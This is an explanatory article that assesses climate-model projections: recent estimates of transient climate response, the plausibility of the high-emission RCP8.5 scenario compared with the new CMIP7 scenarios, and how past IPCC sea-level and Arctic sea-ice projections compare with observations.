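The strongest recent argument that the IPCC's projections are too low comes from *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which had appeared in *Earth's Future* by August. It raises the 90% range for TCR from the IPCC's 1.2–2.4°C to 1.9–2.6°C.

They used an emergent constraint, but first tried to remove internal variability from the observations. In models with many runs, they treated each run's departure from its model's average as variability. They then trained a regression that uses a map of the year's surface temperatures to predict that departure. They applied it to the observed map for each year to estimate how much variability had warmed or cooled the planet, and subtracted that estimate.

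The filter showed that variability had reduced the 1981–2014 warming trend by 0.026°C per decade, enough to lower the estimate of TCR by about 0.2°C. Earlier researchers had used those same years to argue that the hottest models were wrong, which Gyuleva called "really bad luck" in the article by Aris. Over 1981–2024 the effect is only 0.010°C per decade, because the later years were warmer. Based on the filter and the extra decade of data, Gyuleva and colleagues think the earlier estimates were about 0.3°C too low.

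They then used the satellite data, split into shortwave radiation (sunlight) and longwave radiation (heat). The trend in the total imbalance is similar in most models, perhaps because modellers tune them to it, but the split varies widely. A model with a high TCR warms quickly, so it loses more reflective cloud and ice and absorbs much more sunlight, but its warmer surface also radiates much more heat. In a model with a low TCR, both changes are small, yet the total can be the same.

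Gyuleva and colleagues placed each model on a line according to this split for 2001–2024. A model's position on the line correlates with its TCR at 0.73. The observed split lies towards the high-TCR end.

| Observation | Best estimate of TCR (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 1981–2024, unfiltered | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| Temperature, 1981–2024, filtered | 1.8 | Up to 2.3 |
| Temperature, 2001–2024, filtered | 2.0 | Up to 2.6 |
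| Split of the imbalance, 2001–2024, unfiltered | 2.4 | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| Revised estimate | 2.25 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

The temperature and radiation estimates disagree, even after filtering. No model matches both the temperature trend since 1981 and the radiation split, and only one family of models matches both when they each cover 2001–2024. The team took this as some evidence that the real climate has shifted towards the behaviour of faster-warming models, but they couldn't rule out that variability raised the temperature estimate from 1.8 to 2.0°C.

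Their final range is the overlap between the temperature and radiation ranges. This is an odd way to combine evidence, because the more two estimates disagree, the smaller the overlap and the more precise the answer looks. It does little harm here, since weighting the two estimates by their precision, as if they were independent, gives about 2.2°C with a range of roughly 1.9 to 2.6°C.

The choice of years matters more. The same weighting gives about 2.1°C, with a range of roughly 1.7 to 2.5°C, when it uses the temperature trend since 1981 instead of the one since 2001. The team considered an upper limit of 2.3°C based on the longer trend and called it the statistically conservative choice, but preferred 2.6°C because warming has been faster recently. In a conference abstract, Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledged that estimates from shorter, more recent trends are "much more uncertain".

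The result also depends on some assumptions:

- The models share no large error in how temperature, clouds and radiation are related. Armour and colleagues found such an error in the pattern of sea surface warming up to 2014.
- The filter can tell forced cooling of the eastern Pacific from chance, although it learned the difference from models. The tropical studies relied on the same assumption.
- The forcing since 2014 resembles the middle-of-the-road scenario in the models. Globally it does, but aerosols may have fallen in different places.

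Cleaner air increases absorbed sunlight, as a strong cloud feedback would. If aerosols declined more in reality than in the models, the method would therefore overestimate TCR.

Other scientists quoted by Aris were mostly favourable. Drew Shindell of Duke University called the filtering a valuable step but wasn't yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales found the conclusion plausible but said better climate models are needed to do this well. He also said the steep warming of the last few years will raise such estimates "regardless of method". Gyuleva herself said the result needs confirmation from other sources.

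Aris's headline figure of 3.25°C goes beyond the study's findings. A TCR of 2.25°C is 25% above the IPCC's 1.8°C, so he raised the 2.6°C of warming expected by 2100 under countries' current promises by the same 25%. But about 1.4°C of that warming has already happened, and a new estimate of TCR can't change it. Raising only the remaining 1.2°C by 25% gives a total of about 2.9°C.

Two other studies that use the imbalance also suggest more warming, though less strongly. Bimpiri and colleagues found that models with an equilibrium sensitivity of 3 to 5°C best match the imbalance's average size. In *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization*, Douville (2026) combined the imbalance with surface temperatures and concluded that the Earth's heating rate is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. That is more than ten years later than in the raw projections.

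### Hansen's case for 4 to 5°C

In June 2026 Hansen and three colleagues gave four arguments that the equilibrium sensitivity is 4 to 5°C:

- The last ice age was about 7°C colder than the present, not 4°C as scientists long assumed, so the climate must respond strongly to changes in forcing.
- The Earth has reflected much less sunlight since 2000, mostly because of changes in clouds. Without any cloud feedback the sensitivity would be about 2.4°C, and they think a feedback this large implies at least 4°C.
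- The Earth last froze over about 600 million years ago, when the sun was only 6% dimmer. A very insensitive climate would not have frozen.
- Aerosol cooling probably increased between 1970 and 2005, so greenhouse gases had to overcome more cooling than the IPCC assumes.

The climate sensitivity inferred from past warming depends on how much aerosol cooling changed. Greenhouse gas forcing grew by about 0.45 W/m² per decade. If aerosol cooling stayed constant from 1970 to 2005, as in the IPCC's best estimate, a sensitivity of about 3°C reproduces the observed warming. If aerosol cooling grew by 0.5 W/m² over those years, net forcing rose by only about 0.3 W/m² per decade. Producing the same warming with a third less forcing requires a response per W/m² about 1.5 times as large, or a sensitivity of about 4.5°C.

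Nobody measured aerosol forcing in those decades. Hansen's figure comes from one version of a NASA aerosol model, and another version gave an increase of 1 W/m², which would require a sensitivity of 6°C. He acknowledges that this makes past warming the least reliable of his four arguments.

His argument from clouds conflicts somewhat with his explanation of the acceleration. He attributes most of the lost reflection to cloud feedback, but he also says that warming accelerated because aerosols declined, and aerosols affect clouds too. Any cloud loss caused by the decline in aerosols is not evidence of feedback. The ice-age argument is also uncertain, because feedbacks in a cold world with huge ice sheets may differ in strength from those in a warming one.

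Hansen complains that prominent modellers have attacked him personally without answering his scientific points. Both sides have, however, published figures for the effect of cleaner ship fuel. Hansen estimates that it has added at least a few tenths of a W/m² in the past decade, while Forster and Hausfather calculated 0.079 W/m².

The study by Gyuleva and colleagues gives Hansen more support. In the simple model from earlier, with ocean heat uptake set so that a sensitivity of 3°C gives a TCR of 1.8°C, a TCR of 2.25°C corresponds to a sensitivity of 4.5°C. But the bottom of the study's range, 1.9°C, corresponds to about 3.3°C, and Bimpiri and colleagues' range starts at 3°C. This evidence makes a sensitivity of 4 to 5°C a serious possibility, but it does not justify Hansen's confidence of more than 99% that sensitivity is well above 3°C.

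### Which observations would settle it

With typical year-to-year variability, a 20-year trend in surface temperature is only just precise enough to distinguish warming of 0.27°C per decade from 0.35°C, so telling them apart will take until about 2032. The record heat likely in 2027 will raise the short-term trends again without showing whether the underlying rate has changed.

Changes in sunlight and clouds should separate the explanations sooner, because each implies a different future.

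| If the main cause is | Absorbed sunlight should | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Less aerosol | Rise most near regions and shipping routes that cut pollution, and level off when the cuts end | Whether CMIP7 models with updated aerosols match the trend |
| Cloud feedback | Keep rising with temperature, including over remote oceans | Cloud trends where the air was already clean |
| The pattern effect | Rise and fall with the temperature of the eastern Pacific | Whether models given the observed sea temperatures match the trend |
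| Internal variability | Stop rising, or fall back, within a decade or two | A longer satellite record |

The CMIP7 runs may give the earliest answer. Their historical inputs extend to 2021, so they include most of the recent decline in aerosols. If the new models reproduce the growth in the energy imbalance without a higher climate sensitivity, incorrect forcing will be the best explanation for why the older models did not.

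All of the other checks need continuous satellite data. Four CERES satellites are working now, and NASA plans to replace them in 2027 with Libera, a mission with only one instrument, according to Live Science. If that instrument fails before another overlaps with it, researchers will struggle to connect the old and new measurements. Ocean temperatures would still show the Earth gaining heat, but they show a change in the trend only about ten years late.

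## Whether high-emission scenarios exaggerated future warming

A climate model can respond correctly to greenhouse gases and still overstate warming in 2100 if modellers run it with emissions that are unlikely to happen. Critics say this happened with the scenario RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the newest climate models judged such high emissions implausible. Within weeks the US president told the public that scientists had admitted their projections were wrong.

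### One model, four futures

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, FaIR. He used 841 versions of it, which together match the IPCC's assessed range of climate sensitivity. The table gives median warming since 1850–1900 for two CMIP6 scenarios and two of the new ones. In the Medium scenario, governments keep the policies they had in 2025.

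| Scenario | CO₂ emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Average per year | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 7,600 | 99 | 4.7 |
| SSP3-7.0 | 5,140 | 67 | 3.7 |
| High (CMIP7) | 3,820 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Medium (CMIP7) | 2,810 | 37 | 2.9 |

The world now emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, and emissions in SSP5-8.5 average about two and a half times that for the rest of the century. SSP5-8.5 produces 1.8°C more warming than Medium. The same 841 versions of the model produced both warming figures, so none of the difference comes from the model. SSP5-8.5 has nearly 4,800 billion tonnes more emissions than Medium, so each extra 1,000 billion tonnes adds roughly 0.4°C in this comparison.

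Many studies combined a scenario whose emissions were too high with models that warm too much. The raw CMIP6 average for SSP5-8.5 is 4.8°C of warming by 2081–2100. The IPCC's assessed figure for SSP2-4.5, whose emissions are close to those of the Medium scenario, is 2.7°C. Of the 2.1°C difference, 0.4°C comes from the models and 1.7°C from the scenario. If the scenario's effect is subtracted first, the shares are 0.2°C and 1.9°C. So if someone used the raw SSP5-8.5 average as a forecast, 80 to 90% of the excess warming would come from the choice of emissions scenario.

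### What the scenarios assumed

The 8.5 in both names is the forcing in 2100, in W/m². Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, reached it by imagining a crowded world with slow growth in incomes and slow technical progress. The population grows to 12 billion by 2100. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by only 0.5% a year, half the historical rate, and energy demand nearly triples. Renewables improve slowly, so coal use grows almost tenfold, and some of the coal becomes liquid fuel as ordinary oil runs short. (Later accounts usually mention a fivefold increase, probably because they count from a more recent year, when the world was already burning much more coal.)

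SSP5-8.5 reaches the same forcing from nearly opposite assumptions. Its population peaks and then falls to about 7 billion by 2100, but economic growth powered by fossil fuels makes people rich.

Riahi and colleagues built RCP8.5 as an input for the CMIP5 models. It was the highest of a set of pathways meant to span the forcing levels in the published literature, and it included no policies to limit climate change. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, puts it at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Some of those scenarios had total carbon dioxide emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, a much lower pathway.

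### How it became "business as usual"

The label comes from Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5 and called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case", meaning one with low incomes, high population and high energy demand. Energy modellers saw it as one of the more extreme of many possible futures without climate policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame the confusion on poor communication between those modellers and the climate scientists who used their scenarios.

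The choice of pathways probably made it easier to mistake RCP8.5 for the default. A coral-reef paper, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, describes the three lower RCPs as different amounts of effort to cut emissions and RCP8.5 as "business-as-usual". A South Korean study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, went further and described RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue. But emitting forty billion tonnes a year until 2100 would add up to about 3,100 billion tonnes, less than half the total in SSP5-8.5.

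*The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reported that a sizeable share of recent impact studies had focused on RCP8.5. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt wrote that he was happy to stop calling the scenario "business as usual", but that the change was "just not very substantive". The label matters more than that when a study uses RCP8.5 as the baseline for judging policy. The South Korean study estimated what policy could achieve by comparing damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5, and an exaggerated baseline would make that estimate too high.

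### Was it ever plausible?

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world has enough recoverable coal to follow RCP8.5. Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that the scenario was becoming less plausible every year, as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Roger Pielke Jr., who has made a similar case with Ritchie, is harsher. His *Fool Us Once* (2026) calls the scenario "implausibly extreme" and says its misuse grew because nobody corrected the early mistakes.

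When the high-emission scenario RCP8.5 appeared in 2011, continued growth in fossil fuels was a reasonable worry, because global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and clean energy was still expensive. But a tripling of emissions by 2100 was already unlikely. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich goes further in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, arguing that the scenario was implausible before it was published. He thinks China's 2006 target for using energy more efficiently should have ended any belief in endless growth of coal, but this relies too much on hindsight.

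The best-known defence of RCP8.5 is *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm et al., 2020). It found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5's, and that the scenario was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The first finding is true but shows very little about 2100, because it covers only fifteen years at about 40 billion tonnes a year, or 600 billion tonnes in total. The scenario's extreme emissions come decades later, when it assumes coal use will boom.

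Schwalm and colleagues' second argument is that warming thaws permafrost, which releases more carbon, so the air could end up with more carbon dioxide than human emissions alone would produce. ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* summarises their view that such missing feedbacks would bring the outcome closer to RCP8.5, with 3.3 to 5.4°C of warming by 2100. This was a fair point about CMIP5 and CMIP6, because modellers gave every model the same carbon dioxide concentrations for a given scenario, and a high concentration could represent moderate emissions plus strong feedbacks.

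Hausfather's FaIR runs, which allow for uncertainty in both the carbon cycle and climate sensitivity, give the Medium scenario about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100. Unless FaIR badly understates the feedbacks, they could produce RCP8.5's level of warming under much lower emissions, but are unlikely to.

A third, more convincing defence is that extreme scenarios are useful for studying extremes, because strong forcing makes a model's response easier to distinguish from its natural variability. Weak scenarios need many more runs to show a difference. This is a good reason to run RCP8.5, but it doesn't justify calling it the expected future.

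*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* used probabilistic emissions projections and found that the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5 is well below 1%.

### The scenarios for CMIP7

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that SSP5-8.5's emissions "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The figures below are Hausfather's, from the final emissions data released in September. Negative emissions mean that people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they add.

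| Scenario | What it assumes | CO₂ in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming in 2100, with 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | As High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | −1 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | −9 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
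| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | −9 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | As little overshoot of 1.5°C as plausible | −6 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-negative | More overshoot, then large removals | −25 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

The top of the scenario range has dropped for the first time in four generations. When run through the same model, the highest scenarios used with CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 all produce 4.6 to 4.9°C of warming in 2100. The bottom of the range has risen slightly, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the lowest CMIP6 scenarios had assumed, and some overshoot of 1.5°C now seems unavoidable.

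CMIP7 also addresses the carbon-cycle argument. Models that can calculate carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions will do so. Their projected warming will then include any strong feedbacks, so an extreme scenario will not be needed to represent them.

Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and give no probabilities. They designed High to be "as high as plausible", but somewhat higher emissions may also be plausible. In the probabilistic study, the 95th percentile of emissions in 2100 is about 73 billion tonnes, which is 53 billion below SSP5-8.5 (126 billion) but well above High (55 billion). Probabilistic projections also depend on subjective choices, so the difference between the two estimates mostly shows how uncertain the upper limit is.

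### Did scientists retract their projections?

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) points out that the IPCC does not develop or own climate scenarios and has not published anything calling one wrong. Several newspapers and websites repeated Trump's claim. In June, a guest post on Watts Up With That?, *The Justification for Net Zero Has Vanished with the Demise of RCP8.5* (2026), attributed the scenario's "official abandonment" to the IPCC.

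Van Vuuren and colleagues sent a draft of the revised scenarios to about 80 people in late 2023 and opened another to public review in May 2024, contrary to the New York Post's claim that the IPCC had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios. *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026) notes that the revision was regularly scheduled and partly reflects the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels.

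Van Vuuren and colleagues revised a judgement about future emissions. They did not say that carbon dioxide warms the planet less than models had calculated, and a model given SSP5-8.5 today would still produce well over 4°C of warming. The revision doesn't support the conclusion about net zero either. Under the Medium scenario, warming passes 2°C around 2050 and continues after 2100, because temperatures keep rising as long as net emissions stay well above zero.

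The complaint about how people used RCP8.5 is much stronger. Scientists who called the scenario "business as usual" exaggerated the likely future, even if their models were sound. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters warned researchers about this habit in one of the field's leading journals. In May 2025, a White House executive order listed the scenario among its examples of the previous administration presenting science misleadingly.

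High could also be mistaken for a forecast. In September Pielke objected to a *New York Times* article in which Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described results from the new scenarios as "forecasts". He is right about the word, since nobody has said that any of the seven scenarios is likely. He also fears that High will become a way to bring RCP8.5 back. High's emissions in 2100 are less than half of SSP5-8.5's, but its warming by 2150 approaches what RCP8.5 reached in 2100, so a writer could easily quote the 2150 warming without giving the year. Warming above 4°C by 2100 has not been ruled out, however. The *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* from WCRP, the research programme that runs CMIP, says it could still happen under the highest new scenario.

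### How much of the lower outlook is progress?

The Medium scenario projects less warming than SSP5-8.5, partly because governments and companies have made clean energy cheaper and cut expected emissions. The rest of the difference arises because the world was probably never heading for SSP5-8.5.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster separated the two effects by using a more realistic starting point, the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's database. That average gives about 3.5°C of warming in 2100, compared with 2.8°C for a preliminary version of the Medium scenario. They therefore attribute about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C drop to policy and technology. The other 1.0°C, or roughly 60%, comes from replacing a scenario that was unlikely from the start.

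With the final figures, progress accounts for 0.6°C of the 1.8°C drop, or about a third. That share may be too low. Many of the scenarios in the database date from the late 2010s, when clean energy was already getting cheaper, so the starting point includes some of the progress. Climate Action Tracker, a group that estimates warming under existing policies, cut its figure from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. On those estimates, progress accounts for 1.0°C of the 2.1°C drop from SSP5-8.5's 4.7°C, or nearly half.

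Nobody can observe the world without those changes, though, and the no-policy scenarios covered a wide range. If emissions would have followed one of the lowest scenarios anyway, policy achieved very little. Separating the effects of policy from those of technology is even harder, since subsidies in Germany and Japan and heavy Chinese investment in manufacturing helped make solar power cheap.

### Why past checks are hardly affected

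Christy and colleagues' complaint about extreme scenarios has some merit for projections of 2100, but those scenarios can't explain the excess warming in CMIP6's hindcasts because the scenarios only begin in 2015.

Even after that, warming under different scenarios takes decades to diverge. Suppose emissions rose in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes in 2025 to SSP5-8.5's 126 billion in 2100. By 2040 the world would have emitted about 130 billion tonnes more than if emissions had stayed level. At 0.4°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, this adds about 0.05°C. Emissions in SSP5-8.5 grow faster than that at first, but even three times as much extra warming would be smaller than the effect of a strong El Niño. The High and Medium scenarios also reach 2°C within about a decade of each other.

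Errors in a scenario's inputs can affect projected warming sooner when they are large from the start, as they were for the fastest-growing gases in the 1988 and 1990 projections. RCP8.5's emissions started close to actual emissions and were meant to diverge from them later, so temperatures up to 2026 provide almost no test of whether its emissions were too high.

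## Projections of sea level and Arctic sea ice

Climate models have projected global temperature better than sea level or sea ice. For years the IPCC's best estimates of sea level rise were too low, and the models behind its 2007 report simulated Arctic summer ice shrinking at less than half the observed rate. A few scientists then made the opposite mistake and forecast that this ice would vanish by about 2013 to 2016.

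### Six IPCC reports on sea level

Sea level rises because seawater expands as it warms, and because glaciers and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica add water as they shrink. A model that gets the ocean's heat uptake right can calculate the expansion from well-known physics. Ice sheets are harder to model because they flow into the sea as well as melting at the surface, and the flow can speed up when warm water thins the ice at the edge.

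The first range in the table comes from an EPA report on the early projections, the second from the IPCC's mid-1990s *Summary for Policymakers*, and the third from the IPCC's 2001 *Working Group I* report. The ranges are only roughly comparable because their start years and scenarios differ.

| IPCC report | Rise by about 2100 (cm) | Best or central estimate (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | 30 to 110 | About 65 |
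| Second, 1995 | 15 to 95 | 50 |
| Third, 2001 | 9 to 88 | 48 |
| Fourth, 2007 | 18 to 59 | None for all scenarios together |
| Fifth, 2013 (RCP8.5 only) | 50 to 100 | 74 |
| Sixth, 2021 | 28 to 55 (very low emissions); 63 to about 100 (very high) | |

The estimates fell in the 1990s mainly because the IPCC expected less warming. RealClimate reported the much higher figures of 2013.

### How the projections compared with satellites

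Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues (2007), in *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections*, found that satellites had measured a sea level rise of 3.3 mm a year since 1993, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 was less than 2 mm a year. Temperature was also in the upper part of its projected range. They warned that the record was short and that natural variability could explain much of the gap.

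With five more years of data, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* that temperature closely followed the IPCC's central projections once they removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Sea level, however, was still rising by 3.2 mm a year, 60% faster than the best estimate of 2.0. A temporary burst of ice loss probably doesn't explain the gap, because models also underestimated the rise over 1961–2003, at 1.2 mm a year when the observed rate was 1.8.

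The 60% figure is probably a little too high. NASA researchers reported in 2024 that the rate of sea level rise had doubled over 30 years. If the rate increased steadily and averaged 3.2 mm a year over that period, it averaged about 2.8 mm a year in 1993–2011, or 40% above the IPCC's estimate.

Wrong emissions assumptions can't explain the gap between projected and observed sea level rise, because the average projection for 1990–2020 in the IPCC's 2001 *Sea Level Change* tables is between 61 and 66 mm in all six main scenarios. Companion tables for thermal expansion, glaciers, Greenland and Antarctica show which parts of the projection were wrong. The table below interpolates them to 1993–2018, the period for which the Antarctic Environments Portal gives each source's share of the observed rise. It assumes that sea level rose by 80 mm over that period.

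| Source | Projected in 2001 (mm) | Observed (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 33 | 37 |
| Glaciers | 13 | 16 |
| Greenland | 2 | 12 |
| Antarctica | −7 | 6 |
| Water stored on land | Left out | 9 |
| Permafrost, sediment and the ice sheets' slow adjustment since the last ice age | 10 | Not listed separately |
| Total | 51 | 80 |

The projections for thermal expansion and glaciers were good. The projection for Antarctica had the wrong sign because the IPCC expected extra snowfall to outweigh any extra loss of ice. Even if the whole 10 mm in the last row came from ice sheets, their projected contribution would be 5 mm, compared with an actual contribution of about 18 mm.

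The projection also omitted changes in water stored on land. People raise sea level when they pump groundwater and lower it when they fill reservoirs, but neither has much to do with a climate model's physics. Excluding the 9 mm from these changes, the observed rise was about 40% more than projected instead of nearly 60%.

The IPCC's estimate of past sea level rise was lower than observed, a sign that its projections might also be too low. When it added up the known causes of the rise for 1910–1990, it got a central value of 0.7 mm a year, less than half the 1.5 mm in the middle of the range from tide gauges. The 2001 report acknowledged that the sum was "biased low compared to the observational estimates".

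### Why the mid-1990s projection came close

The IPCC's older projection did better. In 1996 the IPCC projected almost 8 cm of sea-level rise over the next 30 years, and about 9 cm occurred. Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the projection with the satellite record in 2025, and Tulane University's announcement, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, summarises their results. The projection underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Greenland alone added nearly 2 cm, according to the announcement.

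If the projected total was only about 1 cm too low while the projected contribution from ice sheets was more than 2 cm too low, the projected contributions from other sources must together have been at least 1 cm too high. These errors partly cancelled, so "spot on" fairly describes the total but not the science behind it. Broecker's 1975 temperature projection was close for a similar reason.

The 2001 tables give only about 6.5 cm of sea level rise for 1993–2023. This projection was less accurate than the one from five years earlier, probably because correcting an overestimate elsewhere left less to offset the missing ice loss.

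Scientists in the 1990s knew little about how warming seawater could destabilise the parts of Antarctica's ice that rest on the seabed, and Greenland's glaciers have also flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw. In *Changes in Sea-Level*, the chapter behind the projection, Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues called the ice sheets a major source of uncertainty. They thought a collapse in West Antarctica was unlikely to cause a large rise in sea level by 2100, but wrote that a lack of knowledge limited their ability to quantify the risk.

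### The range that left out faster ice flow

The IPCC's 2007 range of 18 to 59 cm caused more confusion. *Sea level scenarios for evaluating coastal impacts* (Nicholls et al., 2013) explains that the range covered thermal expansion, small glaciers, surface melting of the ice sheets, and a constant contribution from ice flow, with no further speed-up. The IPCC separately estimated that the top of the range would rise to 76 cm if ice flow increased with warming, but the main table in IPCC (2007) excluded this "scaled-up ice sheet discharge".

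The report stated the exclusion plainly, but people quoted the numbers without mentioning it. Some took 59 cm for the worst case and concluded that the IPCC had cut its upper limit by a third since 2001. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the 2001 range included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, while the 2007 range covered only the middle 90% of the model results and its projections ended about five years earlier.

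The middle of the 2007 range was also doubtful. Rahmstorf and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the middle estimates averaged 34 cm of rise over the century, almost exactly how much the sea would rise at the rate satellites had already measured. The models projected an acceleration, but they started from a rate that was much too low.

### Estimates for 2100 and the ice-cliff dispute

In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely sea level rise between 1995–2014 and 2100 of 0.28 to 0.55 m with very low emissions, and of 0.63 to about 1 m under SSP5-8.5, a very high emissions scenario. Emissions that high are now implausible, so the SSP2-4.5 range of 0.44 to 0.76 m is a better guide to the rise under present policies.

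*Illustrative Multi Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea Level Rise* (Turner, 2023) points out that these ranges include only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. To avoid a repeat of 2007, the IPCC added a separate dashed curve to its graph for unlikely but severe ice-sheet processes under SSP5-8.5. That curve reaches nearly 2 m by 2100.

The most disputed of those processes is marine ice-cliff instability. Floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. If a shelf breaks up and leaves a cliff rising more than about 100 m above the water, the cliff may collapse under its own weight and expose a taller one behind it, which may then collapse too. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard added this process to an ice-sheet model and projected that Antarctica alone would raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 under RCP8.5.

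Nobody has observed a runaway collapse of ice cliffs in Antarctica. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable in West Antarctica, after the loss of its ice shelf. In the simulation, the glacier thinned quickly enough to keep its ice cliff from becoming unstable this century. This result is a good reason to doubt the highest sea level projections, but it covers only one glacier and depends on an uncertain rule for how fast cliffs break.

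About 125,000 years ago, the planet was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times and the sea was probably several metres higher than now, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (Stokes, 2025). This suggests that ice sheets can shrink a great deal under modest warming, but it is weak evidence about how much ice they could lose in a single century.

The uncertainty is large even without ice cliffs. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Today’s Emissions Choices Will Shape Greenland Ice Loss for Centuries* (2025) reports a study in which Greenland adds between 27 and 354 mm to sea level by 2100 under high emissions. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for the IPCC's range of global warming under SSP5-8.5.

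The same campaign group's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a paper suggesting that it may be necessary to plan for at least 1 m of rise this century. This is sensible advice for someone building a sea wall, who loses far more if the estimate is too low than if it is too high, but it isn't a best estimate of the rise.

### Early models lost Arctic ice too slowly

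Sea ice floats, so it barely affects sea level when it melts. Scientists usually measure its extent, the total area of grid cells with at least 15% ice cover. In the Arctic, the extent reaches its annual minimum in September.

Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007), in *Arctic sea ice decline*, compared observed trends with those in the CMIP3 models. They first excluded models whose average ice extent differed from observations by more than 20%, which left 13 models for September and 18 for March.

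| Period | Observed trend (% per decade) | CMIP3 average (% per decade) | Close to the observed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, 1953–2006 | −7.8 | −2.5 | No runs |
| September, 1979–2006 | −9.1 | −4.3 | 5 of 29 runs |
| September, 1995–2006 | −17.9 | −6.6 | 6 runs |
| March, 1979–2006 | −2.9 | −1.2 | 5 of 18 models |

Summer ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the average model. According to Stroeve and colleagues, natural variability had certainly contributed to the loss, because unusual winds between 1989 and 1995 pushed much of the Arctic's thick old ice into the Atlantic, and the thinner ice that remained melted more easily. But the comparison hardly changed when they left out the extreme losses after 2001. The observed trend since 1953 was then −6.9% per decade, and the modelled trend was −2.2%.

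The other explanation was that the models responded too weakly to greenhouse gases. Most of them didn't represent the mixture of thick and thin ice within a grid box. The mixture matters because thin ice melts first and exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight. The two models that best matched observations from the satellite years both included it.

Both explanations were probably partly right. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) reports that several later studies concluded that natural variability contributed at least as much as human influence to the steep losses of the 2000s. Natural variability is harder to invoke as the explanation for a threefold gap over 54 years.

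CMIP5 and CMIP6 came closer to the observations. In 2020 Dirk Notz and other sea-ice researchers found that the CMIP6 average simulated a more realistic loss of September ice for each degree of global warming than earlier generations had. But most individual models could not match both the observed ice loss and the observed global temperature. A model can simulate the right amount of ice loss because it simulates too much warming, so a realistic sea-ice trend alone is weak evidence that its physics is right.

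### The forecasts of an ice-free Arctic

In September 2007 Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low, far below the previous one. That December the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, presented a projection that summer ice could be gone by 2013. In a 2012 paper, he and his colleagues moved the date to 2016, give or take three years. Peter Wadhams of the University of Cambridge also expected the ice to vanish by about 2015 or 2016.

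Maslowski extended a straight-line trend in the volume of Arctic sea ice rather than its extent. His team estimated that slightly under 9,000 cubic kilometres remained in autumn 2007, and that the ice had been losing about 1,100 cubic kilometres a year since 1996. At that rate, it would last about eight years.

Using volume instead of extent made a large difference, because the ice was thinning as well as shrinking in area. Even the steepest trend in extent from Stroeve and colleagues, −17.9% per decade, would have taken around half a century to reach zero. Volume was also much less certain, since researchers had few measurements of thickness and relied heavily on models to fill the gaps.

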